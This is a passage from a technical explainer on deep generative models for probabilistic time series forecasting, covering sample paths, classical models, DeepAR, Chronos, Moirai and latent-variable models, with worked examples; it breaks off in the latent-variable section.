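# Deep generative models for probabilistic time series forecasting and how they are evaluated

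## What does it mean to sample the future of a time series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales, the hourly load on a power grid, or the daily return on a share. Most forecasts of a time series give one number for each future date. *Probabilistic forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. Deep generative models are neural networks that produce such forecasts by sampling. They learn from past data how series tend to continue, then randomly generate many different continuations of the series observed so far, which together form the forecast.

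The main kinds of deep generative model differ in how they draw a sample. Autoregressive networks generate the future one value at a time. Latent-variable models draw a hidden random quantity and convert it into observable values. Normalizing flows, diffusion models and flow matching start from noise and transform it into a series. Forecasting with distributions is older than all of these models. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery point out that the Bank of England already issued its quarterly inflation forecasts as distributions, and that Bayesian statisticians mostly worked with distributions as random samples. Whether neural networks give better probabilities than older models with a handful of parameters is therefore an empirical question.

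People want probabilities from a forecast because they use them to make decisions. Suppose a shop must order stock today to last until the next delivery, and an unmet sale costs it nine times as much as an unsold unit. Adding a unit to the order is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 10%, so the order with the lowest expected cost is the 90% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with probability 90%. Even an accurate best guess of demand does not provide this quantile. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) singles out inventory planning because expected costs depend on the whole distribution. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples, including hospitals planning capacity for an epidemic and grid operators balancing supply against demand.

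### Context, horizon and sample path

Write y(1), …, y(T) for the values observed so far. These are the context, the past values that a forecaster receives. The horizon is the number H of future steps to forecast. The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that the forecaster assigns to the future values, given the context:

p( y(T+1), …, y(T+H) | y(1), …, y(T) ).

The vertical bar means "given". Many forecasters also condition on other information known in advance, such as the day of the week or a planned price.

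As written, this is a joint distribution over all H future values, including how they depend on each other, such as whether a high Monday makes a high Tuesday more likely. The marginal distribution of a single step is the predictive distribution of that step alone, whatever happens at the others. The joint distribution determines every marginal, but many different joint distributions can share the same marginals. As Besher and colleagues note, a probabilistic forecaster may aim at either one, and people call both a "probabilistic forecast".

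A sample path is one draw from the joint distribution, a simulated future with a value for every step of the horizon. A sampler is a model whose forecast consists of such paths.

### Reading a forecast off the paths

N sample paths can be arranged in a table with N rows, one per path, and H columns, one per future step. Each column holds N draws from the marginal distribution of its step. The value with 90% of a column's draws below it estimates the 90% quantile for that step, and the 10% and 90% quantiles together bound an 80% prediction interval. Quantities that depend on several steps are computed row by row. For example, adding up the first seven daily values of each path gives N draws from the distribution of total demand over a week. Similarly, the share of paths in which demand ever exceeds a warehouse's capacity estimates the probability of that happening within the H steps.

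The textbook chapter *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* fits a classical model to a French company's quarterly exports and simulates 5,000 future paths. It takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the sixteenth value across the paths as a 90% interval for sales four years ahead. For the total of the next three quarters, it sums the first three values in each path, which requires no new theory. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), an influential neural forecasting paper from Amazon, uses its network's samples in the same way and gives the quantiles of a future sum as an example.

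Estimates of this kind carry a Monte Carlo error, the error that comes from using a finite number of random draws. If an event has probability p under the model, the share of N independent paths that show it has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / N ).

The standard error of a probability estimated from N sampled paths shrinks as one over the square root of N, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many paths. For an event with a 10% probability, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 paths and 0.3 with 10,000. Rare events require more paths, because with only 100, about nine forecasts in ten will contain no instance of an event whose probability is one in a thousand.

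Sampling more paths gives a better estimate of the model's forecast distribution but does not make the distribution itself more accurate. Evaluating that distribution requires observed outcomes and a scoring rule, a formula that grades the forecast probabilities against what happened.

### A two-day total, worked in full

Suppose a promotion has just ended and a shop still sells 10 crates a day more than usual. Let y(t) be this excess, and suppose that it follows

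y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + e(t+1),

where the shocks e are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Call today day 0, so y(0) = 10. The next delivery is two days off, and the shop wants to know how many extra crates the two days will take.

On day 1 the excess is 8 + e(1), with mean 8 and variance 1. On day 2 it is 0.8 times that, plus a new shock:

y(2) = 6.4 + 0.8 e(1) + e(2).

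The mean is 6.4 and the variance 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. The first shock appears in both days, and so counts 1.8 times in the total:

y(1) + y(2) = 14.4 + 1.8 e(1) + e(2).

The variance of the two-day total is 1.8² + 1 = 4.24. Someone who had only the two marginal distributions and treated the days as independent would add the variances, 1 and 1.64, and get 2.64. The missing 1.6 is twice the covariance of the two days.

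| Quantity | Mean | Variance | Nominal 80% interval | True chance of landing inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 8 | 1 | 6.72 to 9.28 | 80% |
| Day 2 | 6.4 | 1.64 | 4.76 to 8.04 | 80% |
| Two-day total | 14.4 | 4.24 | 11.76 to 17.04 | 80% |
| Total, days treated as independent | 14.4 | 2.64 | 12.32 to 16.48 | 69% |

In this example, the forecast for each day is perfect, but the interval for the total is wrong if the days are treated as independent. A shop that wants a 10% risk of running out should hold 17.04 extra crates. If it assumes independence, it holds 16.48 and runs out about 16% of the time. Adding the two daily 90% quantiles gives 17.32 crates and a risk of about 8%, which is too low because both days are rarely that high together. Assuming independence can also make intervals too wide. If 0.8 is replaced by −0.8, so that a high day tends to be followed by a low one, the true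 variance of the total falls to 1.04, while assuming independence still gives 2.64.

Simulation gets the total right without any of this algebra. If the first random shock is 0.5, day 1 is 8.5. Putting that value back into the equation and drawing a second shock of −1 gives 0.8 × 8.5 − 1 = 5.8 for day 2. The path is (8.5, 5.8) and its total is 14.3. Over many repetitions, the 90% quantile of the totals settles near 17.04, with a standard error of about 0.35 crates after 100 paths and 0.035 after 10,000. Each row of the table of paths holds one path, so shuffling the day-2 column pairs each day-1 value with a day-2 value from another path. Both columns still hold the same numbers, but the variance of the totals drops to about 2.64 because the shuffle removes the dependence between the days.

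How often dependence of this sort changes the answer on real data is a separate matter, which needs evidence from real series.

### The classical forecasters

The example equation is a simple model from the first of three families of classical parametric forecasters. These are statistical models with a fixed equation and few parameters, and analysts usually fit them to one series at a time.

**ARIMA** stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA model predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p values and the last q forecast errors:

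y(t) = c + φ₁y(t−1) + … + φₚy(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_q ε(t−q).

"Integrated" means that the analyst may first replace the series with its successive differences, d times, to remove a drifting level. According to *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models*, p + q is usually 3 or less. Software estimates the weights, the constant and the variance of the errors ε. Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure chooses d with statistical tests, and chooses p and q by minimizing Akaike's information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter. If the errors are normal, the forecast distribution is normal too. Known formulas give its variances, as the lecture notes *Uncertainty Quantification* explain. The two-day example has p = 1, d = 0, q = 0 and no constant.

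**Exponential smoothing** dates from the 1950s and began as a recipe for point forecasts. It keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and moves it by a fraction α of each new error. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of an online textbook, shows how a probability distribution for the errors turns the recipe into a statistical model:

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + ε(t),  ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α ε(t).

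Here ℓ is the level. Richer versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and each version is labelled by its error, trend and seasonal components (ETS). Software estimates α, the starting level and the error variance σ², plus a few more parameters for trend and season. In the simplest version, the forecast for h steps ahead has mean ℓ(T) and variance σ²[1 + α²(h − 1)], so the intervals widen slowly. If the model has a trend whose slope changes over time, the variance grows with the cube of the horizon. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* counts 30 such models, reports analytical results for 15 and recommends simulation for the rest. Errors may be additive or may scale with the level. With the same parameters, these two versions have identical point forecasts but different intervals, so the point forecast alone does not determine the interval.

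**GARCH** models forecast the spread of a series more than its centre. Their home is finance, where the size of daily returns comes in calm and turbulent stretches. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, introduced them as an extension of Robert Engle's earlier ARCH model. In the most common version the return is r(t) = μ + σ(t)z(t), with z a random shock of variance 1, and the variance evolves as

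σ²(t+1) = ω + α (r(t) − μ)² + β σ²(t).

Tomorrow's variance is thus a weighted average of the long-run variance, the variance forecast for today and today's squared surprise. Engle's *GARCH 101* gives an example in which the long-run standard deviation is 1%, the forecast for today was 2% and the surprise was 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.08, which are typical for daily data, tomorrow's forecast standard deviation is √(0.02 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.08 × 9), or about 2.08%. Maximum likelihood, which the next part explains, gives estimates of ω, α and β.

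One day ahead, the GARCH distribution is the distribution of z scaled by σ(t+1), so its quantiles depend on the distribution chosen for z. For a $1 million portfolio in March 2000, Engle estimated a 1% chance that the next day's loss would exceed $33,977 if z is normal, or $39,996 if z has the fatter tails of the observed shocks. Several days ahead, a recursion gives the expected variance, but the actual variance is random. The returns are therefore not normal even when z is, and their quantiles generally require simulation. The *Forecasting* page of arch, a Python package for such models, documents the procedure, which is to draw a shock, compute the return, update the variance and repeat.

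Classical models can sample too, and have done so for decades. They don't need to assume normal shocks. *Prediction intervals*, another section of the textbook, describes the bootstrap version, which draws each future shock from the model's own past errors and then, as an essential step, adds the simulated value to the data before simulating the next one. Besher and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that adds a randomly chosen past error to the point forecast for each step. If those are one-step errors, drawn separately for each day, the two-day total discussed above would have a variance of 2 under this scheme, and the nominal 80% interval would cover only about 62% of outcomes.

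Formulas and simulations both tend to leave out some of the uncertainty in a forecast. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* lists three sources of uncertainty: the future shocks, the parameter estimates and the choice of model. Most analyses count only the future shocks, although the chapter cites evidence that the uncertainty from model choice is likely to be much larger than that from parameter estimates. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, found that intervals tend to be too narrow, since forecasts are often worse on new data than the fit to old data would suggest. A neural network that samples all its paths with one fixed set of trained weights also treats its parameters as known, so its samples leave out parameter uncertainty.

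### What changes when a network learns the distribution

A neural network is a function that passes its input through layers of simple operations with many adjustable weights. In forecasting, the input is the context and the output describes the future. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve a numerical objective on past data, where the "future" part of each example is already known.

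For many samplers that objective is the likelihood. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters under which the values that actually occurred were most probable, or equivalently maximizing the sum of log p(future | context) over the training examples. A model that puts its probability in the wrong place loses, and so does one that spreads it too thinly. There is nothing specifically neural about this: ARIMA, ETS and GARCH software uses the same principle. (Some deep models cannot compute their likelihood exactly and optimize a substitute.)

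An ARIMA model assumes that the centre of the forecast is a linear function of past values and estimates a few weights from the data, whereas a neural network can learn a far more flexible dependence on the context. Some networks still output the parameters of a familiar distribution, such as a normal, at each step, while others also learn the distribution's shape.

Such flexible models need a lot of data, and one series rarely has enough, so deep forecasters usually train a single set of weights across many series. Salinas and colleagues had retail demand in mind, where there are thousands or millions of related products. A shared model can forecast an item with little or no sales history by drawing on similar items, while a classical model fitted to that item alone has almost no data to use. Deep forecasters are harder to interpret, however. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions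 to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, observe that the classical tools for testing hypotheses and analysing structure do not carry over directly to many of the newer models.

Some neural forecasters report uncertainty without sampling. A quantile forecaster directly outputs chosen quantiles of each future step, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and trains on an asymmetric error that is smallest, on average, at the true quantile. Finance used this idea before deep learning too. Engle also estimated the 1% loss of his portfolio this way, and got $38,228. This is enough for a single day's risk but not for the risk of a two-day total. A quantile forecaster could correctly output 9.28 and 8.04 for the two days, but the corresponding quantile of the total, 17.04, can't be calculated from those two numbers alone.

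The same distinction applies to pretrained forecasters, which developers train once on many datasets and users then apply to new series. In "zero-shot" use, the model receives the new series only as context, and its weights don't change. Pretrained forecasters can produce different kinds of output. Many use the transformer network design, and Chen and Wang note that a transformer's output may be means, quantiles, a density or samples. Some products offer more than one of these. Nixtla, the company that makes the pretrained forecaster TimeGPT, documents quantiles and intervals for each future step, and separately a simulation mode that generates complete paths, for questions such as the total cost over the horizon or the chance of ever crossing a threshold.

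## How does an autoregressive network generate a forecast one step at a time?

In the shop example, the simulation drew a value for day 1, then put that value back into the equation to draw one for day 2. An autoregressive network does the same with a learned function in place of the equation. This procedure relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds for every joint distribution.

### The chain rule

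By definition, the probability of b given a is p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a). Multiplying both sides by p(a) gives

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b | a).

For a third value c, treat the pair (a, b) as a single quantity and apply the same rule:

p(a, b, c) = p(a, b) p(c | a, b) = p(a) p(b | a) p(c | a, b).

Repeating this for each step of the horizon, with everything conditional on the context, gives

p( y(T+1), …, y(T+H) | context ) = p( y(T+1) | context ) × p( y(T+2) | context, y(T+1) ) × … × p( y(T+H) | context, y(T+1), …, y(T+H−1) ).

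This factorization is exact for any series. It replaces the hard problem of modeling a joint distribution over perhaps 52 weeks with 52 easier problems of the same kind, each of which is to model the distribution of the next number given all the numbers before it. A single network can supply every factor. The result is approximate because the network is imperfect, receives a limited stretch of the past, and outputs distributions of a particular form.

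### DeepAR's state and output

DeepAR, the Amazon model, is a recurrent network. It processes a series one value at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. The state acts as a summary of the history so far. Write h(t) for the state and x(t) for information known in advance, such as the week of the year. The update is

h(t) = f( h(t−1), y(t−1), x(t) ).

Here f is a stack of long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, whose gates control how much of the old state each update keeps. f uses the same weights at every step of every series. For Amazon's weekly sales, Salinas and colleagues used three layers of 120 units, with 52 weeks of context and a 52-week horizon.

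A second, much smaller function converts the state into the parameters of a distribution for y(t). For real-valued data DeepAR uses a Gaussian, that is, a normal distribution, with

μ(t) = a·h(t) + b,  σ(t) = log( 1 + exp( c·h(t) + d ) ).

The second formula, the softplus function, keeps the standard deviation positive. The network outputs a new σ at every step, so the spread of the forecast can follow patterns in the data, but an ordinary ARIMA model has one error variance for the whole series. In DeepAR's Amazon forecasts, the spread rose in the fourth quarter and fell soon after, whereas the classical model that Salinas and colleagues plotted for comparison assumes that uncertainty grows linearly.

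Training maximizes the sum of log ℓ( y(t) | μ(t), σ(t) ) over all steps and all series, where ℓ is the density of the output distribution. Suppose the network outputs a mean of 8 and the actual value is 8.5. The log density is −1.04 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.2, it falls to −2.43 because the error is then two and a half standard deviations. If σ is 3, it falls to −2.03 because the distribution spreads its probability too widely. Training therefore adjusts σ as well as μ to fit the data.

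In training, the "future" values are already known, so the update always uses a real observation for y(t−1). The log-likelihood is then a direct function of the weights, and standard gradient methods can maximize it. Salinas and colleagues cut many overlapping windows from each series. Some windows begin before the product existed, with zeros in place of the missing sales, which trains the network to forecast new items.

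### A distribution for counts

A Gaussian fits slow-selling products badly, because sales are whole numbers and never negative. For counts DeepAR uses the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean μ and a shape parameter α. The probability of selling z units is

ℓ(z | μ, α) = [ Γ(z + 1/α) / ( Γ(z + 1) Γ(1/α) ) ] × [ 1 / (1 + αμ) ]^(1/α) × [ αμ / (1 + αμ) ]^z,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The variance is μ + αμ². As α approaches zero, the variance approaches μ and the distribution becomes the Poisson, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate.

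A negative binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and a shape of 0.5 has a variance of 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12, three times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The chance of selling nothing is (1/3)², or 11%, compared with 2% under the Poisson. The 90% quantile is 9 units, compared with 7 under the Poisson, so a shop that assumed a Poisson and stocked 7 would run short about 14% of the time. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the negative binomial would put 12% of its probability on negative sales.

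### Drawing a path

Forecasting starts from the network's state at the end of the context. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution for y(T+1), and a random-number generator draws a value from it. The network then updates its state as though the draw were an observation and outputs the parameters for y(T+2), and the cycle continues to the end of the horizon. This is called ancestral sampling. Repeating the process from the end of the context gives another path, and Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths this way.

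Suppose a network has learned the shop's equation perfectly. Its first output is a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first draw is 8.5, the second output has a mean of 6.8, and a draw of 5.8 completes the path from the earlier example. If the first draw is 7, the second mean is 5.6. The second distribution has a variance of 1 on every path, and the remaining 0.64 of day 2's marginal variance comes from differences between the paths' second means.

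The marginal distribution of a later step is an average over many conditional distributions. As *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out, this average need not belong to the distribution family the network outputs at each step, and the forecaster has to estimate it by sampling.

The network has to feed back a random draw to get the variance of the forecast right. If it fed back the mean instead, every path would have the same distribution for the second day, with mean 6.4 and variance 1, and the two-day total would have a variance of 2 instead of the true 4.24. The variance is even further off if the network outputs no distribution at all. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that train on squared error, and so learn only the mean of the next value, and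 then run on their own predictions. For a series like the shop's, the variance across generated series is multiplied by 0.8² at every step, which leaves about 1% after ten steps. A larger network would not help, because the mean is what minimises squared error. A sequential model that samples from a distribution avoids this collapse.

The same sampling step can fill gaps in the data. When a product is out of stock, recorded sales are zero even though demand is not. Treating those zeros as demand lowers the forecast, which lowers the next order and causes more stockouts. Salinas and colleagues propose replacing each missing value with a sample from the model and excluding that time step from the training objective, but they publish no results for this.

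Planners can also use the paths as scenarios. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming*, fed DeepAR's paths into a program that decides how much of several products to make in each period. They scored each plan by the gap between its cost and the cost of a plan made with perfect foresight. On average, plans based on DeepAR's scenarios did 20% better on this measure than plans based on scenarios from a first-order autoregressive model. That model is as simple as the shop's equation, so the result is little evidence of how DeepAR would compare with a carefully chosen classical model.

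### Bestsellers and slow movers

One network for all products has to handle items that sell two units a week and items that sell thousands. The distribution of sales across Amazon's items roughly follows a power law, with very many slow sellers and a few enormous ones. A network's internal functions respond well only within a limited range of inputs, so DeepAR gives each series a scale

ν = 1 + the average value over the context,

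divides the inputs by ν, and rescales the outputs. For the negative binomial, the mean is ν times the softplus of one network output, and the shape is the softplus of another divided by √ν. For the same network outputs, a bestseller therefore gets a proportionally narrower distribution than a slow mover. Dividing the sales figures themselves beforehand would not work, because the negative binomial applies only to whole numbers.

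Because only a few series are large, training that picks windows uniformly at random rarely picks them, and the network fits them poorly. DeepAR instead picks each window with probability proportional to its scale ν, so a product with a scale of 1,000 appears 500 times as often as one with a scale of 2.

Salinas and colleagues also trained a version with the same negative binomial output but without either of these devices. Its average quantile loss was about 50% higher than DeepAR's on a sample of 39,700 Amazon items, 9% higher on the full set of 534,884, and 5% higher on a set of car parts whose sales do not follow a power law. The experiment removed both devices together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

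### Training on real values, forecasting from generated ones

During training, the network receives the true previous value at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. When forecasting, it receives its own draws instead, so it must continue kinds of histories that were absent from training. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

If every conditional distribution a model learned were exactly right, its generated histories would have the same distribution as real ones. Huang and colleagues show that teacher forcing minimizes the divergence between the true and learned joint distributions. By the chain rule, this divergence equals the sum over steps of the divergence between the true and learned conditional distributions, averaged over real histories. When the model is imperfect, an error at one step can lead to a history unlike any in the training data, where further errors are more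 likely. In the worst case, each of T steps can disturb all the steps after it, so an error of size ε per step leads to a total error proportional to εT². This bound is 900 times larger for 720 steps than for 24.

Actual growth can be far slower. In the shop example, if the network has learned a coefficient of 0.85 instead of 0.8, its mean forecast is 0.5 crates too high on day 1 and 1.16 too high on day 5. The error then falls to about 0.3 by day 20, because the series returns to its average. If the true coefficient were 1 and the learned one 1.02, the error would be 0.2 on day 1 and 4.9 on day 20, and would keep growing.

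Salinas and colleagues noticed no harm from the mismatch. They also tried scheduled sampling, a remedy from language modelling that sometimes replaces the true previous value with the network's own output during training, and does so more often as training proceeds. In preliminary experiments, it slowed training without significantly improving accuracy. However, they tested only horizons of 8 to 52 steps, on series the network had trained on.

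Later work on longer rollouts, or runs of generated values, is less reassuring. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that pretrained forecasters were consistently overconfident when they produced long forecasts autoregressively, though less so when each call to the network covered more steps. *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (2026) used scheduled sampling to train networks that predict how a battery ages. This kept the forecasts stable for substantially longer and delayed their divergence from the measurements.

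Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, tested how general such gains are. They first trained a simple classifier to tell real histories from generated ones. Its accuracy generally rose with the length of the rollout, most clearly on ETTh1, a standard set of electricity-transformer data, and only weakly on weather data. This shows that generated histories drift away from the training data at very different rates across datasets. They then compared scheduled sampling with ordinary training in the early, middle and late parts of the horizon. On a simulated chaotic series, scheduled sampling cut the squared error by 3%, 8% and 11% respectively. On ETTh1 it raised the error by 4% to 7%, and on the weather data the differences were within the noise.

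They suggest that the failures occur because the same recent numbers can require different continuations depending on whether they were observed or generated, and a network that receives only the numbers can't tell which they are. Labelling each input as observed or generated turned the loss on ETTh1 into a gain of 4% to 14%, but results on the weather data became erratic.

These later tests of scheduled sampling concern point forecasts. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) raises a more basic objection for models that generate samples, and proves it for sequences of two values. Suppose training replaces the true first value with a draw from the model but keeps the true second value as the target. The target is then unrelated to the input, because it followed a first value that the network never received. The best the network can do is ignore the input and output the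 marginal distribution of the second value. If training always made this replacement, the two values would be independent under the optimal model.

Such a model would forecast each of the shop's days correctly but give the two-day total a variance of 2.64, as if the days were independent. If training replaced half of the inputs and the forecast for day 1 was otherwise right, the covariance between the days would halve and the variance of the total would be 3.44. Point forecast errors cannot reveal the missing covariance. A forecaster who needs the joint distribution therefore has good reason to avoid scheduled sampling, even on series where it improves the point forecast.

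Other remedies don't change the observed inputs or are applied after training. *AROpt* (2026) keeps the forecasting target but changes how training weights the errors at different steps of a rollout. Another approach generates several steps per call, so the network processes its own output less often.

### Convolutions and transformers

The chain rule works with any network that outputs a distribution for the next value. A recurrent network has to process a training series in order, since each state depends on the one before. WaveNet, which DeepMind published in 2016 as a model of raw audio, avoids this during training by using causal convolutions, layers in which each output is a weighted combination of a few earlier values. The spacing between the combined values doubles with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and so on, so ten layers with two inputs each cover 1,024 steps. Because the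 true values are all known during training, the network can compute its outputs for every step at once, but it still has to generate a forecast one step at a time. Forecasting researchers have adopted the design and still use WaveNet as a baseline in studies of newer models.

Transformers train in parallel too. Their central operation, attention, computes for each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. A causal mask restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. *Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok et al., 2023) used such a transformer as a pretrained forecaster. At each step, its input is the date and time and a list of earlier values of the series at fixed distances, chosen to match hourly, daily, weekly and longer cycles. This helps one model handle series with different sampling rates but requires a longer history. To keep outliers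 from distorting the scale, Lag-Llama subtracts the median of the context and divides by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values.

### Student-t distributions and mixtures

Lag-Llama outputs the centre, scale and degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution. Fewer degrees of freedom give fatter tails. With five, about 1% of draws land more than four scale units from the centre, compared with 0.006% for a Gaussian. The network can therefore assign more probability to rare, extreme values without widening the whole distribution. Rasul and colleagues chose this distribution for its simplicity and mention more flexible ones as future work.

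A Student-t distribution is symmetric and covers negative values, so it suits sales or prices poorly. A pretrained forecaster must handle these and many other kinds of data. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Moirai, a model whose output mixes four distributions: a Student-t for general use, a negative binomial for counts, a log-normal for right-skewed data, and a narrow normal for high-confidence predictions. The network outputs the parameters and weight of each distribution. To draw a value, the model picks one distribution at random according to the weights and samples from it. Toto 1.0, a pretrained forecaster from the software company Datadog, mixes several Student-t distributions, according to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*.

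The first version of Moirai is not autoregressive. It divides the series into patches (blocks of consecutive values), puts a placeholder in each future patch, and outputs the distribution parameters for all of them together, so a value drawn for Monday cannot influence the parameters for Tuesday. Its successor, *Moirai-MoE* (2024), keeps the mixture distribution but predicts each patch of 16 values from the patches before it.

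### Values as tokens

A language model predicts the next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, by giving every token a probability. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, turned forecasting into the same task. Their model, now usually called Chronos-T5, works as follows:

1. Compute the scale s, the mean absolute value of the context, and divide the series by it.
2. Cut the range from −15 to +15 into 4,094 equal bins and replace each value with the number of its bin.
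3. Train a standard language-model architecture, T5, to predict the next bin number.
4. To forecast, draw a bin from the predicted probabilities, append it to the sequence and repeat. Then convert each bin to its central value and multiply by s.

Because each bin has its own probability, the output can take any shape, including one with several peaks. Suppose a machine is equally likely to draw 0 or 100 kilowatts in the next hour. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance is centred on 50, a value that never occurs. A binned output can put half its probability near 0 and half near 100. A mixture can do this too if it has enough components in the right places.

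The training objective ignores the order of the bins. It penalizes probability placed one bin from the correct one as much as probability placed a thousand bins away, so the network has to learn from data which bins lie close together. It evidently does, since Ansari and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities covered contiguous ranges of bins, sometimes with several peaks. For a series of pure Gaussian noise, the model's 80% interval matched the true one.

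The costs come from the fixed grid. Forecasts cannot leave the range from −15s to +15s, and neighbouring bins lie 30s/4,093 apart. As *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) notes, a large s makes the grid coarse and a small s makes the range narrow. Two cases show the extremes:

- A series is 1 on every twentieth day and 0 otherwise. Its mean absolute value is 0.05, so the highest possible forecast is 0.75, and the model can never predict the spike.
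- A series fluctuates around 10,000 with a standard deviation of 10. The bins are 73 units apart, so almost all of the fluctuation disappears into one or two bins.

The first problem affects financial returns. If the average absolute daily return is 0.7%, no forecast can go beyond 10.5% in either direction. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) notes that extreme returns fall into a few bins at the boundary. More bins would give finer resolution but leave fewer training examples for each. When Ansari and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary, point forecasts improved modestly, while the quantile loss first improved and then got worse. Later tokenizers learn their codes from data instead of using a uniform grid. *Kronos* (2025) surveys several that it draws on for financial series.

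A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its type of output. Chronos-T5 generates samples, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 predict quantiles. Moirai switched from predicting mixture distributions to predicting quantiles in version 2.0.

### Language models that write numbers

A general language model can forecast without bins by continuing a series written as text. LLMTime, a method from 2023, scales the data, fixes the number of digits and writes each value as a string of digits. The chain rule then applies within each number, so the probability of 137 is the probability of a first digit 1, times that of a 3 after the 1, times that of a 7 after both. Each extra digit makes the implied grid ten times finer. Sampling the text repeatedly gives sample paths, with each value taking several tokens. In tests by Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-T5 clearly outperformed LLMTime on datasets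 that were new to Chronos-T5. They also found that starting Chronos-T5 from the weights of a trained language model was no better than starting from random weights. Neither result settles what current language models can do, because LLMTime was built on GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and the second experiment used bin numbers, so it did not test a model's knowledge of digits. More recent work concentrates on rollout errors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) observes that retraining a large language model to cope with its own output is often too expensive, or impossible because the weights are not available. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a feedback loop that estimates the forecast error and corrects for it during generation. This addresses the stability of long forecasts but not whether the sampled digits occur with the right probabilities.

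### What a path costs

Each new value on a path depends on the previous draw, so the steps of one path must run in sequence, though different paths can run in parallel. The table shows the number of network calls for 100 paths of 64 steps, excluding context processing. All paths share the first call, but each path needs its own call for every later step.

| Model | Output of one call | Calls in sequence | Calls in total |
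|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | Gaussian or negative binomial, next step | 64 | 6,301 |
| Lag-Llama | Student-t, next step | 64 | 6,301 |
| Chronos-T5 | Probabilities of 4,094 bins, next step | 64 | 6,301 |
| Moirai-MoE | Mixture, next 16 steps | 4 | 301 |
| Moirai 1 | Mixture, whole horizon | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantiles, next 64 steps (no paths) | 1 | 1 |

The figure for Chronos-Bolt comes from its default block of 64 steps, described in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026). For longer horizons, the model appends its predictions to the context and runs again.

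Generation time also depends on how long each call takes. Huang and colleagues timed the generation of 1,000 series of 1,024 points. Their transformer took 250 seconds and their convolutional network took 2.4 seconds, although both generated one point at a time. A diffusion model, which generates all the points together, took 35 seconds. Sequential generation is therefore slow mainly when each call is slow, as it is for large transformers. Ansari and colleagues stopped at 710 million parameters because larger models would have been too slow to use, and they estimated quantiles from only 20 paths. If an event has a 10% probability, an estimate of that probability from 20 paths has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

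Longer blocks reduce the number of calls but can make the joint distribution less accurate. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, pretrained forecasters that generate in blocks treat the values within a block as independent, given the past. A model that drew both days of the shop example in one such block would need only one call, but would lose the dependence between the two days.

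## What do latent variables add?

A model that generates a whole block of time steps at once loses the dependence between those steps. A latent variable can restore it, because steps that share one draw of this hidden quantity vary together.

Take a café that has just opened, and measure its daily sales against plan:

y(h) = L + e(h).

Here L is the café's unknown popularity, with mean 0 and variance 4, and e(h) is independent daily noise with variance 1. Each day's sales have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Any two days share L, so their sales have a covariance of 4 and a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. The total for a week has a variance of 7² × 4 + 7 = 203, compared with 7 × 5 = 35 if the days were independent with the same marginal distributions.

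An autoregressive network could also represent this joint distribution, since the chain rule factors any joint distribution into conditional ones. If L and the noise are normal, the second day given the first has mean 0.8 y(1) and variance 1.8, and the third day given the first two has mean 4/9 (y(1) + y(2)) and variance 1.44. The network has to learn this changing average and must be called once for each day. A latent-variable model draws L once and can then generate all the days together.

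Latent variables also let a model build complicated distributions from simple ones. If L is either −2 or 2 with equal probability, its variance is still 4, but each day's distribution now has two peaks.

### The integral and its lower bound

Write c for the context, y for all the future values and z for the latent variable. The predictive distribution is

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | z, c) p(z | c) dz.

The prior, p(z | c), is the distribution of the latent variable z before the future values y are observed. The decoder, p(y | z, c), is a network that maps z and c to a distribution over y, usually one in which the time steps are independent given z and c. The integral averages the decoder's density for y over all values of z, weighted by the prior.

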